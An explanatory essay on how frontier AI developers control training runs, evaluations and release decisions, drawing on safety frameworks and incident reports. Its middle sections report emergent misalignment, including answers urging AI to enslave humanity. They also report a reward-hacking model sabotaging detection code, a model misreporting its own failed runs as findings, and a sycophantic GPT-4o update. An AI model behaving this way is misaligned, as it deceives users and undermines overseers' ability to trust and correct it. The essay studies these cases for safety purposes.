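A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a piece of text. During training, a cluster of computers runs a batch of text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted each token (a word or part of a word), and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The average error is called the loss, and each round is called a step. The learning rate sets how large the adjustments are. At regular intervals, the cluster saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which training can resume.

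*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the training of six models in unusual detail. The largest, with 375 billion parameters, got most of its knowledge from pre-training, which covered 15.1 trillion tokens in 450,000 steps. Mid-training added about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, including longer documents. Post-training used reinforcement learning, in which copies of the model attempted tasks such as searching for information, a checker scored the results, and training reinforced whatever had succeeded. The engineers then merged the copies into one model.

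Little of the engineers' work is skill-based in the way that turning a valve is, but they do type commands and edit settings from habit. A slip such as launching a run with yesterday's settings can waste a lot of computing time. The K2-Horizon team used a tool that leaves fewer opportunities for slips because it has only three operations: starting a run, stopping it cleanly and relaunching it from the latest valid checkpoint.

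Recovering from broken hardware is rule-based, and developers have automated much of it. When Meta trained its OPT-175B model, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts in two months, and *OPT* (2022) estimates that they also caused 70 or more automatic restarts. The K2-Horizon team treated automatic restarts as routine and counted only deliberate changes to the settings, data or code as interventions.

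Choosing the settings beforehand combines rules with reasoning. The K2-Horizon engineers first borrowed a batch size from an earlier model trained on a similar amount of text. They scaled it down, tried it on three small models, and compared it with a batch half as large. The smaller batch reduced the training loss by 2.7% to 5.1%, so they halved the batch size for the large model. On text held back from training, the results ranged from 1.1% better to slightly worse. The borrowed rule was a reasonable starting point, but the engineers had to test it to find out whether it fitted.

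### Loss spikes

The loss normally falls smoothly during a training run. A loss spike is a sudden rise that may pass within a few steps or ruin the run. Developers first improvised responses to spikes, then wrote rules for handling them, and then changed the design of the model's training.

Meta's engineers had no settled remedy for a diverging loss. They found that they could usually recover by lowering the learning rate and restarting from an earlier checkpoint. They also tightened a limit on the size of the corrections, and tried a simpler method of calculating the adjustments but went back to the old one when progress stalled. This was knowledge-based work, done largely by trial and error on the real system. A bad guess wasted computing time but endangered nobody. They published their logbook so that other teams could learn from their experience.

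In the same year, *PaLM*, by Aakanksha Chowdhery and colleagues at Google, described a simple rule for handling spikes in training loss. The largest model's loss spiked about 20 times, at irregular intervals. Each time, the team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data, and the spike did not recur at that point. An engineer can apply this rule without knowing the cause. To test whether the skipped text was at fault, the team trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint and saw no spike. The spikes seemed to occur only when particular data was combined with a particular state of the model, which resembles Reason's unlikely combinations of individually familiar circumstances. A list of batches to avoid therefore could not have prevented them.

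The Chinese company Moonshot AI went further in 2025 and tried to remove a cause of instability. Its report *Kimi K2* traced instability to attention logits, numbers that determine how much one token influences the model's processing of another. With Moonshot's training method these could grow out of control, so the engineers added a step that shrinks the relevant parameters whenever the largest logit exceeds 100. They then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The step works like an interlock, but it guards against only one cause, and one smooth run isn't enough to tell how many spikes the step prevented.

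The K2-Horizon models, which are unrelated to Moonshot's despite the name, still had many spikes a year later. Their developers counted them with a z-score, which measures how far the loss at one step lies above its recent level:

z = (loss − recent median loss)/(1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures how much the loss normally fluctuates. A spike began when z exceeded 5 and ended once z had stayed below 2 for three steps. In one example, the loss jumped from 0.89 to 1.07, a small change in absolute terms but about 15 times the usual fluctuation, and training continued unaffected.

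The largest model had 376 such episodes in pre-training, including those in training that the team later discarded. Its engineers could not predict them, because the one warning sign they examined, the size of the corrections, rose only in the last ten steps before each one. The recipe was also a poor predictor of the risk. Two smaller models were trained on the same data in the same order, but the 7-billion-parameter model needed 43 rollbacks to earlier checkpoints and the 32-billion-parameter model needed 13.

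A monitor handled the large model's loss spikes by rule. Every 30 minutes it checked the latest 35 minutes of training. If the loss had stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and gone above 1.2 at least once, the monitor restarted the run from the last checkpoint before the trouble. These thresholds suited one range of losses. After the team changed the mixture of training data, the normal loss was higher, and it still averaged 0.98 at the end of pre-training. Unless somebody changed the first threshold, healthy training would often have exceeded it. This is the error Reason describes as applying a good rule where it does not fit, and *K2-Horizon* notes that engineers must retune the thresholds when the range shifts.

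The rule's other weakness appeared near step 199,555, when the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500 and spiked again in nearly the same place. Of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked there. A rollback to step 196,000 got the run past this point. If the data were the same, this fits Google's explanation, because the model would have reached them in a different state. The run then had trouble at a later step, and resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 got it through.

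The team had deliberately set no limit on these attempts. It reasoned that repeated failures at one step would draw an engineer's attention to the checkpoint, and the engineer would decide how far to go back. This is a sensible division of work, since the monitor applies the rule and a person takes over when the rule stops working. But if the monitor triggered all forty attempts, at one check every half hour, they took most of a day. A rule that called an engineer after, say, three failures from the same checkpoint would probably have been better.

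### Faults that leave the loss looking normal

A loss monitor cannot catch a fault that does not disturb the loss. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open AI models, had such a fault while training SmolLM3. *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a small model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 11 trillion tokens. After about a trillion tokens, the model was scoring lower on tests than the engineers expected from an earlier, smaller model. No runbook, a team's collection of procedures for known faults, covered the problem.

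The engineers had to rule out one explanation after another before they suspected tensor parallelism, a technique that splits each layer of a model across several processors. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) explains that these processors had all used the same random seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" starting values, when each should have had its own. The engineers corrected the code and restarted the whole run.

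Finding the cause was knowledge-based work, but noticing the problem was not, because the engineers regularly compared test scores with those of an earlier model. Once they published the cause, other teams could check their own seeds in minutes. Restarting was also practical for a model this small. A team that discovered such a fault late in a frontier run would lose far more by restarting, and might be tempted to patch the model and continue.

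*Numbat* (2026), which describes a machine-learning system built from scratch, reports a similar failure. Early training stalled at about a fifth of the target score for 43 passes through the data, or roughly a day and a half, before a person noticed. Nothing had crashed and the loss was still falling. Three programming choices, each plausible alone, had combined to freeze the training. The developers then wrote an automatic check that compares a run's progress with that of a trusted system on the same task. Like a symptom-based procedure, this check can reveal a fault nobody has listed. But it needs a trusted system, which the developer of the most capable model yet may not have.

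Test scores can also raise false alarms. At one checkpoint, the scores of a K2-Horizon model with 3.7 billion parameters fell by about 28 percentage points on a general knowledge test and 15 points on a school mathematics test, with no spike in the loss. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint tested. A rule to roll back whenever a score falls would have discarded training that turned out well, so a better rule would require repeating the test first.

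*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book about reinforcement learning in post-training, turns unplanned failures into rules of this kind. It matches each symptom an engineer might see on screen to the first thing to check. For instance, if the reward rises while test scores fall, the rule is to look at the components of the reward and audit the model's behaviour, but the engineer still has to diagnose the cause.

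### Behaviour that nobody predicted

Training can also change a model's conduct in ways that the loss and ordinary test scores do not measure. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a model supplied insecure code without mentioning its flaws. They then asked the trained model a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. About a fifth of its answers were harmful or hostile to people, including some that said AI should enslave humanity.

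The researchers found this effect by accident. They also trained a model on insecure code that users had requested for a computer security class, and its behaviour stayed normal. The change therefore depended on the apparent purpose of the behaviour in the examples as well as on the code. A procedure that only screened the training data for dangerous topics would probably have let these examples through.

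Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found a related effect in reinforcement learning, which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program report that it has passed its tests. The researchers told a model about such tricks and trained it on real programming tasks where the tricks worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. In about 12% of attempts at one test, it tried to sabotage code for detecting reward hacking.

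Further safety training made the model behave well in conversations like those in the training, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted on its own. A team that tested only conversations could have concluded that the problem was solved.

The study led to a surprising rule, called inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that the cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still learns to cheat on those tasks, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappears, perhaps because training no longer links cheating with bad conduct in general. Anthropic began using the technique to train Claude. Closing the loopholes in the tasks also helps, but the developer has to find them first.

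The effect had been unforeseen, but other developers could now anticipate it and apply a remedy. Anthropic's researchers had deliberately provided the knowledge of cheating, so their results do not show how often the effect arises in ordinary training. The remedy also does not guarantee protection against the next unexpected effect. To guard against such effects, a developer can follow process rules, such as testing the model's behavior widely after each stage of training, under conditions like those of actual use, and keeping earlier checkpoints to return to. The test results also inform decisions about release.

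### When AI systems do the work

AI models now do much of this work themselves or share it with engineers. In a pilot run by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, participants had eight hours to speed up a training script with an AI model's help. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6. The task had a clear measure of success, which many research problems lack.

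Rasmussen's levels describe human mental control, and nobody knows whether an AI system has an equivalent of practised action without conscious control. The questions behind the two-by-two grid, whether the model has a rule that fits and whether anyone foresaw the situation, are easier to apply to AI. A model trained on a large technical literature has seen many rules that people worked out. It may have seen far fewer examples of engineers adjusting a training run in progress, and *Interactive Training* (2025) gives this as a reason why AI agents may not intervene reliably.

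Two evaluations from autumn 2026 seem to give conflicting results on how well models handle problems without a ready-made answer. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. They designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI programmer ran the experiments for all of them. Each attempt had 40 hours on one processor. A model that needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 is twice as efficient. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

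*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

Feedback may largely explain the difference. In TasteVal, the model could see from a score whether each experiment had helped, and the better recent models often kept improving late in the run. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of the problems, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell in efficiency from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts' level, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. In Reason's model, too, people leave a routine only when a check reveals a problem. Without a score, an AI system may get no sign that its first attempt was poor.

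Reusing ideas should not count heavily against the models. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component that was new to the literature in any submission, whether from a model or a human expert. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined published components, and another 20% followed an existing recipe. The problems could evidently be tackled well with known methods.

Models have done worse when the task required a new method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to discover a training technique as useful as one that human researchers had just published. The models' best efforts achieved 15% of the published technique's gains, though the comparison involved only that one technique. *rTaste* (2026) found that most of the small experiments models proposed were sound, but few opened a new direction.

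Judging which research is worth doing also remains difficult. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would give about 50%.

The kinds of mistake matter more than the averages for choosing controls. The strongest human experts in TasteVal began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and ignored any later improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran in an earlier round of Epoch AI's tests. Astra limited the length of responses so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about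 the models it was testing. Lalande had made the opposite mistake with Neptune when he treated a discovery as a recording error.

Process rules suit such mistakes because they can require a repeat with a different random seed, or an equipment check before anyone accepts a surprising result. Jaffe and Sherburn's data offer some support for making models deliberate. In one variant, Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It often wrote down predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the standard version, but the uncertainty range included no improvement, and the cost rose by 53%.

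A developer can also block some actions outright. The TasteVal models could not see the final test data or run experiment code themselves, and an auditor checked each attempt for cheating. Such barriers are more dependable than an instruction for an AI system working overnight, but like any interlock, they stop only the actions their designers foresaw.

The levels in the following table are for an experienced engineer. The controls apply to people and AI systems alike.

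| Task | Level | Suitable controls |
|---|---|---|
| Start, stop or resume a run | Skill- and rule-based | A tool with few commands, and an automatic check of the settings |
| Recover from failed hardware | Rule-based | Automatic restarts, and a runbook for the exceptions |
| Choose the learning rate, batch size and data | Rule-based near the range of earlier runs, knowledge-based beyond it | Small trials before the main run, and a record of why the team chose each setting |
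| Respond to a loss spike | Rule-based | Design changes that remove known causes, automatic restarts with a limit on attempts, then an engineer's decision |
| Explain poor results when the loss looks normal | Knowledge-based | Comparison with earlier runs, authority to pause training, and a log of each explanation tested |
| Prevent known side effects of reward hacking | Rule-based | Tasks with fewer loopholes, inoculation prompting, and audits of behaviour |
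| Find and explain unexpected changes in behaviour | Knowledge-based | Wide tests under realistic conditions after each stage, earlier checkpoints to return to, and reviewers from outside the training team |
| Design experiments and interpret the results | Rule-based for known recipes, otherwise knowledge-based | Test data kept out of reach, repeats with different seeds, written predictions, and independent review of the conclusions |

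## Sorting the tasks of evaluating and releasing a frontier model

A developer tests what a model can do and how it behaves, then decides whether to release it and with what safeguards. Computers do some of this work overnight, while other parts depend on experienced people talking to the model until they notice something odd.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran on ChatGPT updates at the time. OpenAI used fixed sets of questions to measure skills such as mathematics and coding. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. For the most capable models, OpenAI also tested whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and used red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared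 their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. Experts also spent time with each new model, which the company informally called "vibe checks".

The following table sorts work of this kind by Rasmussen's levels. As with training, the levels are an inference from public accounts.

| Task | Level | Suitable controls |
|---|---|---|
| Run and score a fixed test | Automated, or rule-based | Scripts, and a check that the test ran as intended |
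| Compare a score with a threshold | Rule-based | A written threshold with a safety margin |
| Attack the model to find weaknesses | Rule-based for known attacks, knowledge-based for new ones | A library of known attacks, and rewards for outsiders who find others |
| Interpret a borderline score, or results that conflict | Knowledge-based | Independent reviewers, and a default decision if they cannot settle the matter |
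| Look for dangers nobody has defined | Knowledge-based | Time with the model, testers from varied backgrounds, and authority to delay the release |
| Withdraw a model that behaves badly after release | Rule-based once somebody has noticed the problem | An earlier version ready to restore, and a named person who can order the change |

Even a fixed test can produce a result that needs interpretation. A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, or that the testers didn't find the right way to elicit it. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently than in ordinary use. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

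### How a threshold becomes a rule

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. It usually includes capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. Pistillo (2025) explains in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* that the developer defines in advance the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue without further protection. If a model meets them, the developer adds the protection or, if that isn't enough, stops.

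*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a more exact version of this rule, which pairs a measure of risk with a measure of how well the safeguards work. To take an invented example, if the model raises beginners' success rate at planning a dangerous experiment from 10% to 30%, the developer's filters must stop 99% of attempts by hired attackers to get the same help. If the filters stop only 90%, the developer has to pause until they improve.

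To write such a rule, somebody has to foresee several things:

- the danger, and how a model could contribute to it
- a test that measures this contribution
- the score at which the risk becomes unacceptable
- a safeguard that would reduce the risk enough, and a way to test it
- what to do if the safeguard doesn't work

Developers have had trouble with the third item. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that other industries often set limits on risk itself. British nuclear regulators, for example, consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Such a limit is a more principled basis for a decision than a test score, but estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk limits to help set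 capability thresholds, basing decisions mainly on those thresholds, and not treating risk limits as a strict decision rule until the estimates improve. This caution seems right, since even in the nuclear industry two methods of estimating the same human error can differ by a factor of ten.

The wording of a threshold can also leave much of the decision open. According to Pistillo, critics of OpenAI's first framework noted that reasonable people could disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon means. Anyone who applies a threshold like that has to decide part of what the rule means.

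Dangers missing from the list are a bigger problem. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%, and most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. The scoring involved judgement, and one of the researchers had led the work the criteria draw on. It also covered written commitments, and a company may search for unknown dangers without promising to. But a company can easily drop a search it hasn't promised when a release is late.

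### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's tests of behaviour had generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the good results and went ahead with the release.

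By Sunday 27 April, the company could see something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is another example of the unlikely combinations of familiar circumstances that Reason described.

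OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's published guidelines for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But no release test measured it, and nobody had told the expert testers to look for it. As with the relief valves at Babcock & Wilcox's reactors, some people knew about the danger, but the procedure did not cover it.

The A/B test was particularly unsuitable for catching this fault because people often like to hear that they are right, so the more the model flattered its users, the better it was likely to score. A measure that improves as the problem gets worse is more dangerous than no measure, as the operators at Three Mile Island discovered with a misleading gauge.

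OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision. The calculation for leaving a procedure supports this view. Delaying a routine update by another week would have done little harm, so even a weak doubt justified a closer look. But the testers' warning is easier to interpret in hindsight. Some of them were mainly concerned about tone and style, and OpenAI does not report how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If they object to most updates, an objection is only weak evidence of a problem.

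OpenAI responded with two kinds of rule. It added sycophancy tests to the release process, which should help against this fault. It also committed to treating behaviour problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. The second rule could catch a fault that has no test yet, if someone is willing to delay a release because of an impression.

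### Claude Opus 4 and the threshold nobody could rule out

A month later, Anthropic faced an ambiguous result for which it did have a rule. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set a threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reached the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make, obtain or use such weapons. Models above the threshold required a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

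According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some tests related to these weapons. Some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. But Anthropic could not establish whether it had crossed the threshold. The company observed that models take longer to assess as they get closer to a threshold, which may delay the answer in the cases where it matters most.

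The policy did not require a definite answer. According to Anthropic's announcement, the stronger standard also applied if the company had "not yet determined" that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, continued to evaluate it, and kept the option of removing the protections if they proved unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that had also improved on the tests, did not come close enough to the threshold to raise the same concern.

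A default of this kind turns part of a knowledge-based problem into a rule-based one, much as symptom-based procedures do for a reactor. The evaluators still have to work out what the test results mean, but the protections are in place while they do.

The default worked partly because Anthropic had expected a model near the threshold and had begun building the protections before it knew they would be necessary. One protection was a set of classifiers, which are separate AI models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of harmful information. Another was a limit on how fast data can leave the company's systems, which makes it harder to steal a model. The classifiers used some extra computing power and would sometimes block legitimate questions, but Anthropic could accept these drawbacks for a model that might not need the protections.

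A default would be much harder to apply where no adequate safeguard exists. Stelling and colleagues found that for loss of control, where an AI system escapes human direction, companies mostly described open research problems instead of safeguards. The rule "if in doubt, apply the stronger protection" is then unusable, and the only cautious default is to wait. The case also does not show how well the protections worked. Anthropic expected its first version to have flaws, and attackers had already found a small number of potentially effective ways around the classifiers. The company said it knew how to fix them.

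### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic's policy also includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up the development of further AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions. The first is that the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that automated research is plausibly the cause, rather than, say, faster growth in computing power.

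A doubling is hard to measure, and Anthropic and outside evaluators spent much of 2026 disagreeing about how to assess the danger. In May, the evaluator METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

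In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report was less certain, giving a central estimate just below two and describing a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated from one of the company's leading indicators that progress had sped up 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

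METR also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic carrying out its own assessment, with access to internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

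An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so it doesn't show whether progress has doubled. METR also used March 2024 to October 2025 as its comparison period, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and somebody has to decide when that was. The choice matters because if AI had already sped up progress during part of the comparison period, the same current rate produces a smaller ratio. Applying the threshold is therefore knowledge-based work, even though the threshold is numerical.

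Outsiders can't check most of that work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence. Readers therefore have an independent opinion but must take the reasons for it largely on trust.

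Cotra argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, and that a doubling is more dramatic than it sounds. A model's capability depends on both computing power and methods. If all the extra progress comes from methods, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research work must have grown by the square of this figure, or four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find, so Cotra's rough guess for the current increase is ten times. She stresses that this is very uncertain, and the squaring step depends on a very simple economic model.

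In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it declared that it had met the threshold. It based that declaration on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

Because the policy uses the word "expect", Anthropic could make this declaration without settling whether the true figure was 1.9 or 2.1. A threshold that covers expectations gives people more time to prepare, which is valuable if the danger could grow quickly. It also gives the company more discretion, because a developer that did not want to declare the threshold met could have forecast slower progress.

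### What the frameworks fix and what they leave open

By the time of the declaration, Anthropic had loosened the link between its thresholds and its obligations. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, mainly because catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down to add safeguards while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead. It also thought the old policy had created perverse incentives. A threshold that triggers expensive safeguards gives a company a reason to find that its model is below the threshold.

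Anthropic's current policy lists capability thresholds alongside the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry, and sets out the company's own planned safeguards separately. Each rule still has an "if" condition, but the "then" action is now partly advice to other developers. The old policy committed Anthropic to reducing its models' risk to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did.

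The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses two fixed capability levels. A model with "High" capability in a dangerous area needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. An internal advisory group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leaders make the decision. The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection.

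The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release. The level determines when someone must write the argument, and reviewers then have to judge whether it is convincing.

All three companies thus try to fix in advance what triggers a response, and leave more of the response to judgement. This division is reasonable when nobody yet knows which safeguards will work. Its weakness is that the people exercising the judgement also want to release the model. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" attached to major steps like pausing development, and often could not tell who made the final decision. Only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to an executive risk officer.

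### Waiting without knowing the danger

In November 2026, Anthropic also took two steps that did not depend on a model reaching any threshold. It delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and it adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the delay would give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the parameters a thief would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the delay.

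Both steps work as process rules. A developer can wait 14 days without a particular danger in mind, just as an operator can stop a vibrating pump before finding the cause. How people use the time matters more than the wait, because if nobody examines the new model during the 14 days, its faults will just appear two weeks later.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated how long such measures would delay two milestones. His group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts AI development. The second row covers the longer wait that Amodei proposed for legislation.

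| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, if Anthropic keeps it up | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

By contrast, the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thought this estimate slightly too low. Anthropic lost relatively little progress because its other research continued during the delay.

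These figures are medians with wide uncertainty. The estimate for the longer wait also generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small model improvement. Lifland's group favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, so it has a reason to present smaller steps as inadequate. Days of delay are a poor measure of a pause meant to improve security. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the pause could have been worthwhile even if the next model arrived on almost the same date.

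Waiting periods still require some foresight. Somebody has to decide which models are new enough to count, and a company could avoid the rule by making many small improvements instead of one large one. Whoever writes the rule also has to consider whether waiting is safe. Amodei described six weeks as a substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

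A limit on computing power is another rule that does not depend on identifying the danger. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power, have independent auditors check the figures, and move computing power from capabilities research to other uses. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI research, by a year. They belong to the same forecasting group as Lifland, so this is not an independent second opinion. Such a cap would also slow harmless research, because it doesn't distinguish between harmless and dangerous work.

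### The case for binding rules

People who want binding rules argue that a company can change a voluntary policy when it becomes inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. Several companies also measured their risk relative to that of competitors, so the industry could lower its standards together. Anthropic's explanation for loosening its policy strengthens the case for binding rules, since a law that applied to every large developer would reduce the disadvantage of slowing down alone.

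Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they manage risks from models they use internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), will also require annual independent audits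 of large frontier developers from 2028.

These binding laws consist mainly of process rules about publishing, reporting and auditing. They leave each company to choose its own thresholds and safeguards, which suits a field where legislators cannot foresee the dangers. But a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to write a vague one. Anthropic keeps the framework it uses to comply with SB 53 separate from its voluntary policy, which it says reflects what best practice should be even where that goes beyond the law. A company may be more ambitious in a document that cannot lead to a fine, but outsiders then have less power to enforce its most demanding promises.

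In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) called for stronger federal rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Quartz (2026) reports that the proposal included mandatory independent testing and government power to block or delay releases that pose catastrophic risks. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposed speed limits on AI that improves itself, and evaluators who work inside each company with roughly the same access as its employees. Anthropic would have to follow these rules too, but they may also protect the largest companies from competition if only those companies can afford to comply.

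### The case for reasoned safety arguments

The alternative to detailed rules is to make the developer explain why a particular model is safe in a particular use, in an argument called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Safety cases belong to a style of regulation that sets goals and leaves open how to meet them. A developer has to identify the hazards, show how it has reduced each one, and support the argument with evidence. Because the argument concerns one system in one setting, it can address features that no general rule covers. Feakins and colleagues therefore object to proposals to turn safety cases into fixed standards.

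They also criticize many AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release and on the failure of tests to find anything wrong. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and a successful test is only part of the evidence. This criticism is useful for dangers that tests may miss. A developer could, for example, explain how it chose the training data and rewards, and how it looked for unexpected side effects. But AI developers understand the effects of training much less well than engine designers understand why their decisions make an engine safer.

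Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, takes this objection further. Nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies could continue dangerous development with the reviewers' approval. Westover also thinks that stopping only when a safety case fails may be too late.

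Feakins and colleagues recognise the danger of a rubber stamp, which safety engineers call "paper safety". They propose building the argument throughout development, so that it can affect decisions while changes are still possible. This would help a company that wants to find its mistakes, but it would do less to restrain one that mainly wants permission to continue, unless an outsider can inspect the evidence and refuse.

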